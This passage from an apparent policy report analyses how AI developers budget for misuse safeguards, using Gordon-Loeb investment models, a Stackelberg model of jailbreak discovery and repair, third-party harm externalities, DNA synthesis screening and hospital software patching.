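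Later work showed that the limit is not general. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers a threat that a company can eliminate entirely by spending b:

S(z, v) = v · (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 from there on

When k is just above 2, the best spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. A small adjustment to the curve makes it satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Dropping one condition on the smoothness of the curve allows k to approach 1 and the best spending to approach 100%. Each dollar then removes almost as much risk as the one before, so if the first dollar is worth spending, it is worth continuing until the risk is gone.

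Willemson also cites earlier counterexamples by Kjell Hausken, in which the chance of a breach follows other curves, including an S-shaped one where the first dollars spent on defence achieve little. The S-shaped curve may fit classifiers better than steadily diminishing returns do, because a half-finished classifier can miss so many attacks, or block so many customers, that nobody would use it.

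Gordon and Loeb also assume the threat stays the same however much the company spends. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts the model to attacks that arrive in bursts, as they might after somebody publishes a jailbreak. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to the defences. It finds that Gordon and Loeb's method usually produces too low a budget, and that a defender may rationally spend as much as the entire potential loss. A developer can still use the rule about the last dollar, but 37% of the expected loss is not a safe ceiling for its budget.

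### Cheap attacks and fast repairs

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines how to divide a budget between finding weaknesses before attackers do and repairing them after a successful attack. In a Stackelberg game, one side, here the defender, commits to a plan, and the other sees it before responding.

Both sides then race to find the same weakness. If the attacker finds weaknesses at rate q and the defender at rate m, the attacker wins with probability q/(q + m). He can use the weakness until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate. The expected time for which the system is compromised is therefore

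W = q/(q + m) × 1/μ

The attacker decides how hard to search. If he gains g for each unit of time that the weakness remains usable, searching costs him c per unit of effort, and each unit of effort raises his discovery rate by r, then he gives up when

m · μ ≥ g · r / c

If attacks become half as expensive, the defender has to double the product of the discovery and repair rates to deter them.

In one numerical example with arbitrary units, attacks are very cheap. A defender who can pay only for better discovery has an expected compromise time of 0.79 and a total cost, including expected losses, of 6.57. A defender who can also pay for faster repairs puts all the extra money into repairs, which lowers the compromise time to 0.30 and the total cost to 4.10. The formulas imply that the attacker still succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 79% against the first defender, so most of the improvement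 comes from ending successful attacks sooner.

When attacks cost almost five times as much, deterrence becomes the best policy for both defenders. Deterrence costs 2.58 with faster repairs and 3.40 without them. When attacks cost even more, the existing defences are enough and neither defender spends anything extra.

On a closed service, red teams and bounties correspond to m, and patching speed corresponds to μ. The case for paying for fast repairs probably carries over to misuse that continues for as long as the jailbreak works, such as fraud or repeated hacking. It is weaker for an attacker who needs one answer about a weapon, because he gets it in the first hour. Majumdar and Chavan chose illustrative numbers and did not account for the legitimate requests that a hasty patch would block. Their model does not cover released weights, because it assumes that the defender can always repair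 the system. As μ approaches zero, the compromise time grows without limit.

They also conclude that finding and fixing weaknesses can eventually be finished for a fixed, finite set of attacks, provided that testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack and that new updates don't undo old repairs. How long this takes depends heavily on how many attacks each repair blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks in ten families of 100, and each test tries one at random. If a repair blocks only the attack that revealed the problem, their formula gives an average of about 7,485 tests to block them all. If it blocks the whole family, the average is about 29.

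But the set of possible attacks grows as models accept longer inputs and use more tools. Even if defenders eventually fix each attack, there may always be another they haven't fixed yet. AISI found new universal jailbreaks in each round of testing GPT-5.6, which is consistent with this.

### Who bears the harm

All these budgets assume that the defender counts the whole loss. But the victims of a misused model are mostly strangers to its developer, so a developer can rationally spend less on safeguards than would be best for society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may invest too little in preventing harm to third parties, and the US Council of Economic Advisers (2018) made the same point about ordinary cybersecurity in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*.

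Gordon and Loeb's first function shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose misuse would cause $400 million of expected harm, and the first $100 million spent on safeguards would halve it (the figures are invented).

| Share of the harm the developer bears | What it spends | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $41 million | $283 million |
| 25% | Nothing | $400 million |

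A developer that bears a quarter of the harm spends nothing on defence, because even the first dollar would reduce its own losses by no more than a dollar.

Developers bear some of the harm. Publicised misuse can drive away customers or lead to a government order, and Anthropic gave up sales when it paused its releases in November 2026. A company that publishes weights has less to lose from misuse, because it may have no commercial relationship with the people who run the model.

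*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada study, finds that companies spend too little on security when their clients can't see how much they spend. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or by making companies bear more of the cost of attacks. The problem is harder with AI misuse, because the victims are usually not the clients. Even a client who could see how strong a model's safeguards were might prefer weaker ones, because the model would refuse less often.

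FAR.AI's proposed standard would set a minimum. The alternative is liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites distorted levels of care as a reason to direct liability for such risks to frontier developers. Liability is of limited use against catastrophes because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. It also requires tracing the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if the attacker ran a copy at home with the safeguards removed.

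### Screening DNA orders

Spending on defences outside the model can also reduce the harm from misuse. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA, and the supplier can check both the order and the customer. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, these checks lower the chance of success, whether or not the person has help from AI.

In the earlier example, suppose screening halves the chance of success from 10% to 5%. Expected harm per year falls from $20 million to $10 million with the guarded assistant, and from $50 million to $25 million with the unguarded one. Screening therefore prevents 2.5 times as much harm if attackers have a model without safeguards. It also protects against people who use no AI. The two defences partly substitute for each other, since the assistant's safeguards prevent $30 million of harm a year without screening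 and $15 million with it.

Screening DNA orders seems cheap. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, a free automated system, and a test of it on more than 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers found no random false alarms and estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be denied. Approved laboratories can attach a digital exemption to their orders, much as vetted users can get past a model's classifiers.

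If each denial took an hour of a specialist's time at $100, following up 100 a day worldwide would cost $3.65 million a year. On the assumptions used earlier for Claude, the improved classifiers would cost a single provider with 100 million requests a day about $3 million a year. The DNA figure excludes running the software and checking customers' identities, so the full cost is higher.

When screening DNA orders is voluntary, even a small cost can deter companies from doing it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that some companies skip screening to save money, which puts those that bear its "modest cost" at a disadvantage. According to NTI, a security organisation, the fixed costs of screening weigh more heavily on suppliers as DNA gets cheaper. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reported in February that the United States did not require all suppliers to screen,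 although recipients of federal research money had to buy from those that did. It cites an estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened.

A gap of that size is a serious weakness. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can go straight to one of them. If he doesn't know, and one supplier in five would fill his order, trying five at random gives him a 67% chance of success (1 − 0.8⁵), though each refusal might draw attention to him. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* therefore recommends that public information leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. It also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and other technology executives asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Mandatory screening would cost AI developers little, since the suppliers would do it.

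DNA screening does nothing about toxins extracted from plants, explosives or hacking, so a developer can't treat it as a general substitute for safeguards.

### Patching software

The equivalent defence against hacking is to repair the software that attackers target. The evidence on repairs concerns time more than money. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems to install a repair. Once a repair is written, the hospital still has to test it and make sure that it doesn't break other programs.

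At the average pace, a hospital takes more than 15 months to install a repair, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. A hospital that started work on the day a closed model found a flaw would still be vulnerable long after an open-weight model could find the same flaw. The adaptation buffer therefore does little to protect such a hospital unless it can install repairs more than twice as fast.

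Engineers can get stronger guarantees, at a much higher price, by proving mathematically that a program has certain security properties. Guo and colleagues note that this took tens of person-years for seL4, the core of a small operating system. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, even 20 person-years would cost $4 million, and updates to the program require new proofs. AI has since become much better at proofs, so the price may have fallen a great deal.

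In 2025, Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because both can use the same tools to find flaws. They thought AI could also help defenders test and install repairs faster, and recommended giving them early access to new models. OpenAI's Daybreak programme provides such access, but finding more flaws sooner helps a hospital only if it can also install the repairs sooner.
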